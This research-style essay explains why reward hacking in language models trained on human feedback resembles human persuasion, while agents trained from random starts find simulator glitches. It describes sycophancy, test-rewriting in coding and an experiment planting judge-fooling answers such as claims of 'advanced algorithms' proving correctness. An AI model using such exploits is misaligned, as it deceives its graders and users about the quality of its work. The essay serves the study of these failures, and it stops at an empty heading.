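# Why the exploits of language models trained on human feedback look like human persuasion rather than simulator glitches

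## How reward training works and what an exploit is

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a computer-controlled racing boat that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets for points, instead of finishing the race. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that in April 2025 ChatGPT told a user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

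The boat-racing program and the language model both learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. An exploit, also called a reward hack, is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. No person would race a boat the way that program did, but plenty of people would praise a bad plan to please whoever proposed it. Language models trained on human ratings tend to develop exploits of this second, recognisably human kind. One explanation is that they enter reward training already able to produce human text and very unlikely to produce anything else, so most of the behaviour that training can reinforce is human-like.

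### Proxy reward and true reward

The system being trained is called the policy because it is effectively a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The reward is the score its actions earn. Designers can rarely compute the quality they care about (the true reward), so they train on something they can compute (the proxy reward). For the boat, the true reward was racing well and the proxy was the game's score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect how well the boat raced.

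Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the proxy and the true reward the proxy gap. In their account, reward hacking happens when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows precisely why it is very hard to write a proxy that leaves no room for this. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other. Over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, the only exceptions are trivial, such as a reward that never varies.

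So exploits are unsurprising, but the theorem does not show which one a given training run will reach. The boat and the chatbot differ in which exploit their training reached.

### A language model as a policy

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, most of it written by people. They train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a text gives a probability for the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. It generates text by drawing a token from its predictions, appending it, and repeating the process.

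Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a forum discussion, a model has to represent the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles. They compare the pretrained model to an author who can voice a vast range of characters.

The distribution is also concentrated on a tiny fraction of possible texts. The GPT-2 model that OpenAI used in its early experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different passages of 24 tokens. A policy that picked tokens at random would almost never produce an English sentence, whereas a pretrained model produces mostly English sentences.

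To apply reinforcement learning, engineers treat each response as one episode of a game. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. Each action only adds a token to the text, so a model that only writes answers has no simulator bugs to exploit and can exploit only whatever scores the text. This explains part of the contrast with the boat. The restriction no longer applies once a model can run code or edit files.

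### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores that predict human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning produced the starting policy, the policy in place when reinforcement learning begins. The prior is the set of probabilities that the starting policy gives to possible outputs.

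Next came comparisons. Contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. On rankings for some 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training fits the gap between two scores to the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

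$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them, and if answer A leads by one point, about 73% of raters should choose it. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted the other raters' preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

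In the last stage the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which the team collected no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the policy to get higher scores. An exploit can enter this pipeline at two points. Raters may approve of a bad answer, or the reward model may give a high score to an answer that no rater would have liked.

The team also subtracted a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting policy, and it is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If the trained policy is much more likely to give an answer than the starting policy was, the answer needs enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had used the same penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*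 and gave several reasons for it. One was that the reward model had only seen text from around the starting policy, so its scores were less reliable on text far from that. In their tasks on writing style, raters judged style alone, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Answer keys, test suites and other models as judges

A judge is whatever gives the reward, and it need not involve people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a mathematical answer with a key or runs code against a test suite. This check is exact but narrow. Wang and colleagues note that a rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a lucky guess with invented working as to a real derivation. Developers also prompt language models to grade answers. This is inexpensive and covers tasks with no answer key, but Yang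 and colleagues list known biases of such graders, including a tendency to favor long answers and answers in a particular position.

Companies combine these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the signals the company uses. The update that led to the praise for the joke business plan had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy).

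### How a rewarded answer becomes more likely

Whatever the judge, the usual training method is a policy gradient. The policy writes a batch of answers, the judge scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly the expected score for an answer to that prompt. It then adjusts the network to make the tokens of better-than-expected answers slightly more probable in their context and the tokens of worse ones slightly less. The two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they calculate the baseline. PPO trains another network to estimate it, while GRPO averages the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. In both, an answer that the policy never writes is never scored, so training can't reinforce it directly. Its probability can still change, because all answers share one network.

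In an early experiment, this loop produced an exploit. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each. After training, the share of summaries that opened with the first three words of the source had risen from 1.3% to 28.3% for Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles, and the model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers' explanation is that the model already copied some of the time, the copied sentences were accurate, and the raters had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instruction to penalise copying.

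The raters also preferred these summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that some raters were checking for copying, which is quick, instead of judging quality. The starting policy already copied, and copying earned reward because of how people work when they are in a hurry.

### Three claims

The explanation for the human look of language-model exploits joins three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

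1. The prior decides which exploits the policy samples, and so which ones training can reinforce.
2. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy near human text.
3. A judge that reacts like a person rewards what works on people.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives direct evidence for the claim about the prior. Its testbed keeps the true reward out of training and uses it only to detect hacking. Two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit the proxy reward during RLVR. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of these examples (1.2%) showed hacking, but they had a large effect on how much the models hacked later, although Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

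The summarisation experiment partly supports this. After reward training, the model that Ziegler and colleagues had first fine-tuned on human-written summaries copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, compared with 71% and 98% for the model without that fine-tuning. But before reward training, the two models had opened with the source's first three words about equally often, so how common an exploit is at the start cannot be all that matters. The quality of the alternatives probably matters too. On news articles, the fine-tuned model was accurate in 19 of 30 summaries before reward training and the other model in 6 of 30, so copying offered the fine-tuned model less of an advantage. On Reddit posts the gap was only 8 to 6, which is too small to fully explain the difference in copying.

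The training recipe also affects when a model begins to hack. In *SimHack* (2026), runs that shared a starting policy began at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the number of sampled answers or the learning rate. It is therefore safer to make claims about which exploits a model can reach than to predict when one will become dominant.

Researchers also disagree about whether reward training adds anything that pretraining did not supply. Marks and colleagues expect misbehaviour in AI assistants to look familiar, with causes such as ambition or resentment, because they think training mostly selects among characters the model can already play. They contrast this with networks that learn chess or Go from a random start, without human examples. But they also cite small models that seem to have learned chess skills from scratch during fine-tuning, and they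 are unsure how widely their account applies.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting policy, which keeps it close to human text only if the starting policy writes like a person. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding tasks on which the untrained model hacked the grader 0.0% of the time. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the rate reached 49.8% under the prompt used in training. A strong KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also blocked most of the useful learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. An exploit too rare to show up in a test before training can therefore still appear in about half the answers afterward.

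Wang and colleagues argue that the reward model, which is separate from the policy, picks up easily learned features that regularly won approval from raters, such as an authoritative tone, and that the policy then produces more of them. But a reward model is also a network with faults of its own. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of each kind of failure: long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that score well because of quirks in the reward model's training. OpenAI anticipated the second kind in 2016, when it warned that learned reward functions could have "unnatural" regions of high reward.

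### Two meanings of "looks like persuasion"

An exploit can look like persuasion in two senses. The output can be fluent text that a person might have written, and it can win approval for the same reason it would win a person's. Praise for a bad plan fits both senses, whereas Lambert's strings of rare tokens are not fluent text and do not win approval for a reason that would win a person's.

Programming gives the clearest examples of exploits that are human-like but not persuasive. A model that rewrites a test so that its broken code passes may produce tidy code of the kind a dishonest programmer would write, and for an easily recognised motive. Marks and colleagues would count this behaviour as human-like, since they mean more by the word than the use of natural language. But it is not persuasion in the sense that involves a judge's reasons, because the pass comes from running the altered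 test.

The copied summaries are a harder case. People wrote the sentences and raters approved of them, but the raters approved because they took a shortcut in checking, not because the text persuaded them.

The prior and the KL penalty mainly affect whether the text is fluent. The judge determines whether the text wins approval for the reasons a person would approve of it. A policy that starts from human text and trains against an answer key should still write fluently while it cheats, but flattery would not raise its reward because no person is grading it.

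## Exploits found by agents that start from random behaviour

Before language models, researchers collected exploits from agents that were not trained on human text and, in most cases, had no human judge. Such an agent began with random settings, so it acted almost randomly at first, and training built on whatever happened to score well. The best-known cases date from 1994 to 2019.

### Arcade games

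In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, which reappear after a while. The agent circled in a lagoon, timing its circles to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. It did this without exploiting a bug in the game.

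The Atari game Q\*bert had a bug. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents on the game's score with an evolution strategy, a simple search method from the 1970s. The method starts from a network with about 1.7 million random weights, makes 798 copies with random noise added, lets each copy play, and moves the weights towards an average of the 50 best.

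One agent waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The kill earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had just lost, so it could keep repeating this instead of clearing the first level.

Another agent cleared the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the previous best score by a learning program as around 24,000.

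The agent could not do this reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games that differed only in how long it sat idle at the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. The agents from the other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, so they missed the bug.

### Simulated bodies

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by mutation and selection. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep up their speed. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

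Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in the simulator, which calculated motion in small steps using an approximation that became less accurate when things moved fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. When Sims rewarded jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

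A later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out. These repeated pushes moved the robots along the ground.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, though he had expected a long search. These solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

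Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't tell from it how often evolved agents cheat. Not every exploit in it is strange, and a lazy student might try the one found by GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. The tests for a broken sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair returned an empty list every time.

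### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects and had no human games to copy.

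At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers did not expect any further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it took the box with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

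Packt Hub lists other tricks from the project. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When leaving the area carried no penalty, hiders in rare cases picked up a box and ran with it forever. Baker and colleagues deducted 10 points from agents that strayed too far.

Most of what these agents learned looks human, though they are best known for box surfing. They barricaded rooms and climbed over walls, as children do. A random start therefore doesn't guarantee strange behaviour. If a task has only a few good solutions, a random search may find the ones people use.

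The team also trained agents in this simulated world to seek out situations they had rarely encountered, with no game to win. According to OpenAI's post on the project, these agents moved objects around in a seemingly undirected way. They had no human examples either, so the game's reward must be part of why the forts look human.

### Why random behaviour reaches these exploits

An agent playing Atari chooses among 18 joystick actions. Six are basic and the rest combine them, as *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains. If an untrained policy gives all 18 the same probability, the chance that its next five actions match a given sequence is

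$$\left(\frac{1}{18}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{1{,}889{,}568}$$

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives 200 million frames as the standard length of a training run, or about 38 days of continuous play. Agents commonly hold each action for four frames, so a run contains about 50 million choices. A policy that stayed random throughout would produce any given five-action sequence about 26 times, whether it was a sensible dodge or a series of jerks that no person would think of trying.

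The real odds can be lower or higher than this. If a bug works only from one position on the screen, only the attempts made there count. Several joystick inputs often have the same effect, which makes the effect more likely than any one sequence. The policy also stops being random once it finds some reward. The calculation applies to agents that choose each action at random, but the Q\*bert agents always took the action their network ranked highest. Their randomness was in the network's weights, which, like random actions, had no bias towards human play.

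Joystick games have so few actions that an agent can start learning from random ones, but a policy that picked tokens at random would almost never write a sentence.

The simulator also helps agents find and repeat glitches. It accepts any input at any moment, however pointless. Q\*bert ran on a console with 128 bytes of memory, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so its programmers presumably had little room to guard against odd inputs. Because Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, an agent that stumbles on a glitch can repeat it exactly by taking the same actions from the same starting point.

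Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm they called the Brute, which replays the best action sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. The researchers then made the joystick "sticky", so that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

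Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game where agents can exploit bugs through perfectly timed actions. With a sticky joystick, a series of 20 timed inputs, each different from the last, would register as intended about 0.3% of the time. Designers can therefore make some exploits impractical without changing the agent.

The last factor behind these exploits is a reward computed by a program. For Atari games, software extracts the accumulated score. Universe, the platform behind the CoastRunners experiment, detected the state of the game from the screen, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018). In both setups, a higher number counted as better play, even if a person would not have found the play sensible. A human judge does not always prevent exploits, since a robot hand that also learned by trial and error fooled human raters. How often an exploit earns reward early in training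 depends on both the policy and the judge, so the next section combines them in a quantity called exposure.

### Longer exploits need rewards along the way

Random search is unlikely to find a long sequence of specific actions. There are about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten joystick actions, so a random policy would need some 71,000 standard training runs to expect to produce a particular one. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) explains that when an agent must get N actions right before it sees any reward, the search time grows exponentially with N.

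In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of the separate stages, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Yet the boat's loop and the box surfing take far more than ten actions. The agents could learn them because reward arrived along the way. Suppose an exploit takes 20 joystick actions. If reward comes only at the end, a random policy needs about 10^25 attempts. If reward comes after every fifth action and the agent keeps what it has learned, it needs four searches of about 1.9 million attempts each, or roughly 7.6 million in all. The boat collected points at every target, so it could learn to hit one and then the next. The seekers had been using ramps for about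 280 million games before they learned to ride boxes.

Designers often add intermediate rewards to make a hard task learnable. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat-racing game CoastRunners to show the risk, because the points for hitting targets made circling the highest-scoring policy. Designers can avoid this by rewarding only changes in a fixed measure of progress and subtracting reward when progress is lost. A boat that returns to where it started then gains nothing overall.

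Salimans and Chen avoided the search problem differently. They recorded one human game of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind mistakes, and started the agent just before the end of the recording. Each time the agent could match the human score, they moved the starting point back a little, until it was playing from the beginning. The agent finished with 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 for the recording.

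Salimans and Chen's algorithm rewarded the agent only for its score, not for copying the human player's moves, yet much of the agent's play mirrored the recording. The agent also used a feature the researchers hadn't known about, a key that reappears after enough time. This result comes from a single run, because training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and they didn't have the resources to repeat it. Still, it suggests that starting the search from situations in a human's play can make the agent's play look human even when the reward stays the same.

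### Human players use glitches too

Human players use similar exploits, so it may be unfair to call these alien. In a 2018 announcement, OpenAI showed an agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a Sonic the Hedgehog level for a higher score. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, also pass through walls, which they call clipping. Hemmingsen (2020) notes in *Code is Law* that in most games a run without glitches cannot beat the record.

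Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners treat a game's code as its physics rather than its rules. He compares a glitch to the Fosbury Flop, a backwards high jump that nobody had expected but that broke no rule. Games allow much bigger surprises than athletics because programmers write code that is good enough for the play they have in mind, and it can behave very oddly outside that. Scully-Blaker similarly separates the rules players assume from the rules the code enforces. On this view, the strangeness comes from the simulator, and anyone who searches it hard enough for speed or points will find the same glitches.

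Starting from random behaviour seems to explain where the exploits come from, but not why ordinary players so rarely find them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave people a small platform game without instructions. They finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the game so that ladders and enemies were no longer recognisable, a second group needed about 6,500. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what the pictures represented.

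In a larger game, the researchers hid every visual clue about what the objects were and how they worked. The average time to finish rose from 1.8 minutes to 20 minutes, average deaths rose from about 3 to 40, and the players' paths became almost completely random. People look purposeful in a new game largely because they can guess what they are supposed to do, and without those guesses they too wander about and bump into things.

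Speedrunners know how a game is meant to be played and look for ways to subvert it, using detailed knowledge that a community has built up. A random agent can find the same glitch without knowing that there was an intended way to play. So "alien" describes the agent's search better than the behaviour it ends with. The simulator determines which glitches exist, and the starting policy affects which of them an agent is likely to try early on.

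Lehman and colleagues report that even the original developers of Q\*bert didn't know of the bug after decades of play. This is only weak evidence that people could never have found it, because those developers had made a different version of the game.

In 2016 OpenAI suggested human demonstrations as one fix for the circling boat, reasoning that nearly all people would try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would too. This depends on whose play the agent copies, since recordings of speedrunners would put the glitches into its starting policy.

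## Why a policy finds one exploit and not another

An agent that had imitated speedrunners would sometimes slip through a wall on its first attempts. Training would then reinforce the trick, because it increases the frequency of any behaviour that earns more reward than the policy's average. How fast an exploit becomes more frequent depends on how much reward it earns and how often the policy already uses it, and one equation combines these two factors.

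### The growth equation

Sort all possible responses to a prompt into patterns, such as worked solutions, refusals and bare claims that the answer is correct. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy writes pattern $i$, and $r_i$ the average reward that pattern earns. A language model gives each option a numerical score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Suppose the patterns work the same way, with a score $\theta_i$ for each:

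$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The policy's average reward is $\bar{R} = \sum_j p_j r_j$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up what this does to the average reward gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

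Policy-gradient training moves each score in proportion to this quantity. A pattern's score rises if the pattern earns more than the average, and the push is proportional to how often the policy already writes it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give this derivation and also work out when the probability itself follows the same rule:

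$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. It holds for a variant of gradient training called the natural gradient and, for small steps, when each update carries a penalty for moving away from the current policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the common algorithm GRPO without such a penalty, the pattern's probability enters a second time, so a pattern that starts out rare grows even more slowly than the equation predicts.

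Training also tends to strengthen a policy's initial preference for one exploit over another, even when both earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two patterns both earn the highest available reward, plain gradient training keeps increasing the ratio of the more common one to the less common one.

### Patterns a policy never writes

If $p_i$ is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is also zero, however large the reward. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. Softmax never gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but the barrier exists in practice because a training run contains a limited number of responses.

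Suppose a judge gives full marks to one particular string of thirty random tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^141 such strings, and a model trained on human text gives a typical one even less than an equal share of the probability. A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. The policy would write the winning string fewer than 10^-136 times on average, so it would almost certainly never find the flaw. But a pattern that the policy writes once in 100,000 responses has a slightly better than even chance of appearing at least once in the run.

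The calculation depends on the judge accepting a single string and giving no reward for a near miss. If the judge accepted a huge number of different garbled strings, their combined probability could be high enough for the policy to find one. If it gave partial credit for the first few tokens, training could assemble the string in stages, as the boat learned to hit one target and then the next.

Researchers in machine translation ran into this limit before RLHF became common. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct token earned 2 points, the ten tokens most probable at the start earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable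 only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely moved even after a million steps. In their real translation system, the reference token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the places where the model's first choice was wrong.

Choshen and colleagues suspected that much of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning in translation did not come from the reward, because a constant reward also concentrated probability on the most likely tokens. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disagreed in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When they subtracted an average reward as a baseline and explored more during sampling, more of the correct tokens moved up from the lowest ranks. When a model had to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text, informative rewards raised its score on a standard translation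 measure by up to 6.7 points, while a constant reward brought no notable gain.

So a policy can still learn a token that starts at a low rank, though it takes longer. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer also say that every method they tried would fail from a random start, because a random policy never produces a translation that earns any reward.

### Exposure

When a judge only accepts or rejects outputs, the reward for an exploit is its false-positive rate, which is how often the judge accepts a wrong output that uses it. The exploit's propensity is how often the starting policy produces it. Its exposure is the product of the two, the rate at which it earns reward when training begins.

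Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One exploit has a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 60%, and another has a propensity of 0.3% and a false-positive rate of 90%:

$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.60 \approx 3.1 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 0.003 \times 0.90 \approx 0.7$$

The second exploit fools the judge more easily, but the first earns more than four times as many rewards per step. Someone who tested only the judge would worry about the second exploit, even though the policy is more likely to find the first.

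The judge's overall accuracy is even less informative about which exploit a policy will find. Rad and colleagues analysed judges that err at random, and found that wrong answers as a group become less likely during training as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Random errors slow training, but a policy can learn to exploit errors only when they are tied to a recognisable pattern that it can produce. One judge in the next experiment was 96.7% accurate on a balanced set of the policy's ordinary answers, yet on 90% of problems it accepted an "answer" that began "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems".

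### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which exploit a policy will adopt first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward.

The researchers studied 14 families of fake answers that had fooled such judges in earlier work. These answers included a lone opening brace, random characters, the bare words "Thought process:" and claims of authority such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

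The policy almost never wrote these fakes on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Several are good English, but text has to be a likely response to the prompt before training can reinforce it, and a model asked a maths question nearly always attempts some maths.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with fakes. Each of the 14 patterns appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared once at each level. Since a judge's false-positive rates stayed the same across the three versions, any change in the winning exploit had to come from the policy or from chance.

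Before each run, they measured the false-positive rates by submitting each fake answer to each judge on 471 problems, and the propensities by drawing 4,000 responses from the fine-tuned policy for each level of difficulty. Then they trained for 300 steps of 256 responses each. In each test, they measured the share of responses that showed a pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

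The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three fine-tuned policies. In six further runs, each with its own starting policy, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the propensity alone predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

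Two of the six runs resemble the worked example. The policy made the claim about advanced algorithms in about 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy made the claim about theorems in 0.4% to 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The more common claim took off first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50.

Exposure also gives a rough idea of timing. If an exploit takes off after collecting a more or less fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. In the main runs, the step $t$ at which the first exploit took off followed

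$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$$

where $x$ is the number of rewards per step that the exposure implies. An exploit that starts with 3.1 rewards per step should take off around step 88. One that starts with 0.7 should need about 410 steps, by which time a 300-step run is over. In the six two-pattern runs, the exploits arrived sooner than the formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, though all of them fell within the range that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

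The evidence that propensity itself causes exploitation is a little weaker. None of the three control runs, which used the same fine-tuning without planted patterns, led to exploitation, whereas all three matching runs with planted patterns did. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploitation also became more common as the dose rose, from 0 of 112 cases at the lowest dose to 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. But this trend just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The test had little power because all nine cases involved the same four patterns, so even the clearest possible result would have given p = 0.017.

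### Hard prompts

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step did not lead to exploitation.

The growth equation suggests why, since what counts is reward above the average. GRPO compares each response with seven others to the same prompt. On easy problems most of the others are correct and earn the reward too, so an accepted fake barely stands out. On hard problems it may be the only response in its group to earn anything. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, which gives a rewarded response in a group of eight with acceptance rate $q$ an advantage of

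$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

Exposure leaves out the average acceptance rate, which caused its one mistake in the ten runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance. In four of those runs, they blocked one pattern by rule to see which would replace it. In one of the four, the pattern they expected had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's responses, so the pattern earned little more than the average and did not become more common. Subtracting the average acceptance rate from the false-positive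 rate gives a score closer to the growth equation. Across the main judges, that score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, though it also predicted the wrong replacement in this run.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so predictions based on it stop holding as the policy changes. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the first exploit was the fake that the judge accepted less readily. In three of those four, the other fake took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. In one of these three, which resembled the worked example, the claim about advanced algorithms took off at step 50 and the claim about theorems at step 70. By step 300, the claim about theorems had replaced the one about advanced algorithms.

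As an exploit spreads, the average reward rises towards the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. Once nearly every response is a claim about advanced algorithms, the average is about 61%, and a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time scores well above that. Ordinary attempts at hard problems score below the average, so they keep getting rarer. In all six runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit take off, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

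The policy can switch to a better exploit only if it is still producing that exploit in some of its responses. In the other run that resembled the worked example, the policy had stopped making the claim about theorems before it could switch, and it kept using the first exploit until the end of the run. The prior therefore has the most influence over which exploit the policy finds first. After that, the judge's preferences matter more, but only among the patterns the policy still produces.

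### "Certainly" and "python"

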